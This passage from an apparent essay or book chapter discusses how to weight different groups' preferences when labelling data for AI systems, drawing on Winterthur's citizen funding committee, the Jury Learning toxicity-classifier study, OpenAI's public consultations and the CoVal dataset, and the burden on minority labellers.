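Building the models also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mainly about travel time. Several volunteers gave the recipients' needs just as much weight. One volunteer considered the algorithm fair, but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff put less weight on poverty and access to food than she did.

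### Weighting purposes instead of people

In Winterthur, Switzerland, a foundation lets residents drawn by lot distribute money to local cultural projects. Yang and Scheurer (2025) report in *Komitee Equal Shares* how the 38 members of the 2025 committee set the weights in their own voting rule. The members agreed on eight criteria and divided points among them. "Curiosity and learning" came first with 19% and "tradition and history" last with 6%. They also had to decide how much of the budget should follow the criteria rather than individual votes. Their proposals for the criteria's share ranged from 20% to 80% and averaged 49.5%, so they settled on half.

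Each member and each criterion then had a share of a virtual budget. Small groups discussed how well the projects met a criterion and gave the projects points for it, and members also gave points of their own. A project received money if its supporters could jointly cover its cost. The committee funded 43 of 121 proposals this way, for about 379,000 francs. Afterwards, a "voting receipt" showed how much of each project's funding came from each criterion and each member.

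A developer could reserve part of the total weight for a criterion such as "does not demean people". Labellers would not have to reveal their religion for the criterion to carry that weight. But the developer would still want members of the affected religion to help judge whether responses meet it, since other people may miss some insults.

The committee also set its weights before reviewing the proposals, which made it harder to choose weights that favoured a particular project. This is a good practice for developers to copy. If a developer sees that B needs a group weight above five and then picks six, people will reasonably suspect that it chose the weight to make B win.

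Of the 32 committee members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their chances to take part in the selection. One complained that individual voices were "somewhat lost" beside the criteria. But the committee was giving away a foundation's money, and the applicants, who had the most to lose, had no vote.

Both groups of participants also shared a broad aim. Labellers who want opposite things may not agree on weights so easily. Suppose the hundred labellers in the joke example set the group weight by averaging their proposals, as the food charity's participants did. If all ten members propose nine and all ninety non-members propose one, the average is 1.8, and A still wins. The majority would then control the weight meant to limit its power. If only members chose, they could pick a weight of ten and win whenever they all agreed.

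People might agree more easily on a general rule before anyone knows which prompts will come up. Someone outside a religion gains nothing when its members' preferences get extra weight on jokes about it, but may be a tenant or a patient and gain when the same rule gives those groups extra weight. People who expect never to belong to an affected group would have less reason to accept the rule.

### When the operator chooses

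*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a system set the weights, in this case for a classifier that detects toxic comments. The program learns to predict how each labeller in a dataset would rate a new comment. The operator chooses the makeup of a simulated jury of twelve, specifying, for example, how many jurors should be women or Black. The program then draws a hundred juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of these averages.

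Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the answers. Without this choice, 74% of the labels behind a classifier would have come from White labellers. Non-White jurors held about three-quarters of the seats on the moderators' juries, 2.9 times their share in the original data. To match this with the original labellers, a developer would have to weight each non-White labeller between eight and nine times as heavily as each White labeller. The share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high as in the original data.

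Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. When they explained why some groups should have more say, seven mentioned relevant experience or knowledge, and six mentioned marginalisation or past harm. These reasons are close to the arguments from knowledge and from stakes.

The form they filled in may also have influenced their choices. It listed seven options for race, and the average jury included 5.7 of them. Someone who spread the seats evenly across all seven would have given about 86% of the seats to labellers outside the White category. A developer who asks people to choose weights should therefore expect the answers to depend partly on which groups the form names.

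On average, the new juries changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions. Labellers tended to disagree more about the comments whose decisions changed. Two people who had rated the same comment disagreed 46% of the time on these, compared with 37% on the rest. Some decisions might have changed even with the original mix of labellers, because the comparison was with a different kind of classifier. The 13.6% figure shows only that the choice of jury can matter, since nobody asked the targeted groups whether they preferred the new decisions.

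Each moderator composed a single jury for all comments. Gordon and colleagues also describe juries that change with the comment, which is closer to the InstructGPT suggestion. In their example, six seats stay fixed, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". A real system would need a better way to identify the affected group than looking for hashtags.

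Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator choosing a jury could leave out a relevant group or select racist jurors, and that a platform might blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They want operators to publish the make-up of their juries and let anyone try out alternatives. Their program can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. In the joke example, if jurors voted as their groups did, A would win if four of the twelve jurors were members, and B would win if five were. Most people would find a number of jurors easier to discuss than a group weight.

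### What OpenAI has published

With chatbots, the developer usually makes the final decision. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose changes and that staff from a range of departments approve the final text. The company also collects public comments and has made many changes in response.

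OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more systematic consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts on subjects where values differ. A language model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

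An average of 80% could hide a much worse fit for a small group. If a tenth of the participants had agreed with the model only half the time, and everyone else 83% of the time, the average would have been the same.

OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared. Its internal reviewers adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. One of their reasons for keeping the final say, and a sensible one, was that participants judged single responses and could not easily see what would happen if millions of people used the same permissive rule, for instance to spread political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges that disagreements among participants are important but left them to later research.

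Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) took up some of that work in *CoVal*. The participants also rated criteria for what a good response to each prompt should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict one another. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

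In the full version, a criterion that a response meets adds

average rating × (number of raters)^¼

to the response's score, before the total is rescaled. A criterion that sixteen people rate at 5 on average adds 5 × 2 = 10. So does one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10. The formula gives one person's strong wish a good deal of influence, but not because the response affects that person. One of the prompts comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. A woman's rating of a criterion for that prompt counts exactly as much as a man's.

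Both versions did about equally well at predicting how people would rank new responses, matching the combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. This doesn't show that the shorter version treats minorities well, because the majority may have outvoted them in the combined ranking.

Neither the 2025 consultation nor the CoVal scoring rule gives extra weight to an affected group. OpenAI or its competitors may still do so elsewhere, because companies make many training decisions that such projects don't cover. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models learn from millions of human judgements and "quietly shape" what OpenAI's models learn. A developer could weight those judgements without changing its public rules. OpenAI has written that deciding which values AI systems should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective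 input". In the 2025 consultation, OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the public's input.

### Whether equal weights are easier to justify

A developer who announces a group weight of six will have to explain why it isn't four, since response A would win with four. People who disagree about how much a joke hurts will disagree about the weight too. Equal counting avoids that argument, and anyone with access to the votes can check that the developer counted them equally.

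Gordon and colleagues reply that a classifier cannot satisfy everyone, so its maker has to choose whose judgements to follow, and that majority voting makes this choice implicitly. Muhumuza and colleagues also deny that majority voting is neutral. At the food charity, for example, one vote per model would have given recipient organisations 35% of the vote and staff 13%, largely because the charity had few staff who handled donations and the researchers capped the size of the other groups. Equal votes for each group would have given both 25%. Either arrangement could be called equal, so someone would have had to choose between them.

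This is a good reply to anyone who thinks equal counting needs no defence, but it doesn't show that all weights are equally hard to defend. Critics can use a census to check whether weights match the population, but they have no comparable record of how much each group has at stake. A developer who departs from equal counting therefore has more to explain, particularly where the harm is disputed.

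Laws sometimes give affected people a special say. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) mentions an Indian law of 2013 that requires 80% of affected families to consent before land is acquired for a private company. If a chatbot needed consent from 80% of members before telling joke A, it could not tell the joke, because only 20% of them prefer it.

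The land law is easier to defend than a group weight for jokes because an elected parliament passed it and it is fairly clear which families will lose their land. The eviction letter is more like the land law than the joke is, since it is also clear who may lose a home. But the law gives families a veto, and a veto for tenants might block any letter a landlord could use.

A developer who does use a group weight could make it easier to challenge by publishing something like Winterthur's voting receipts. For the joke, with a weight of six, the receipt would read:

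| | From members | From non-members | Weighted total | Head count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 12 | 60 | 72 | 62 |
| Response B | 48 | 30 | 78 | 38 |

A critic could see at once that the weight reversed the result and that a slightly lower weight would not have. For very small groups, the developer would have to publish totals across many comparisons, so that nobody could work out how a particular member voted.

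### The burden on members

Weighting a group's preferences also requires members willing to read jokes, slurs and threats about themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that members of targeted communities review such content, but warn that repeated exposure is psychologically harmful, especially for people who are badly paid or unpaid. At a minimum, they want appropriate pay, voluntary participation with clear warnings, and mental-health support. They also caution against assuming that participants speak for the whole community.

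The way a developer builds the weighting affects how much abuse members have to read. Suppose three members and three non-members judge each of a thousand comparisons of jokes about the minority. Members then have to make 3,000 judgements, which is 300 each for ten people or 60 each for fifty. Recruiting more members means each one reads less, but more people are exposed to the abuse. If one member with a group weight of three replaced the three members, the group would have the same influence with only 1,000 judgements, but the result would be noisier.

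Voluntary participation can also change the result, because members who find the jokes most hurtful may be the first to decline. If four of the eight members who prefer B declined, A would win by 78 to 66 even with a group weight of nine. The developer might then underestimate how much the minority minds the joke. Asking people why they declined could reveal this, as long as they were free not to answer.

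Simulated juries also reduce how much members have to read, because a program predicts their reactions to new comments from their earlier ratings. Gordon and colleagues' program was off by an average of 0.65 points on a five-point scale when it predicted Black labellers' ratings, while an ordinary classifier was off by 1.12. The researchers still warn that misrepresenting minority views can do substantial harm, and they advise developers to have people audit the predictions, which would also require some members to read abusive comments.
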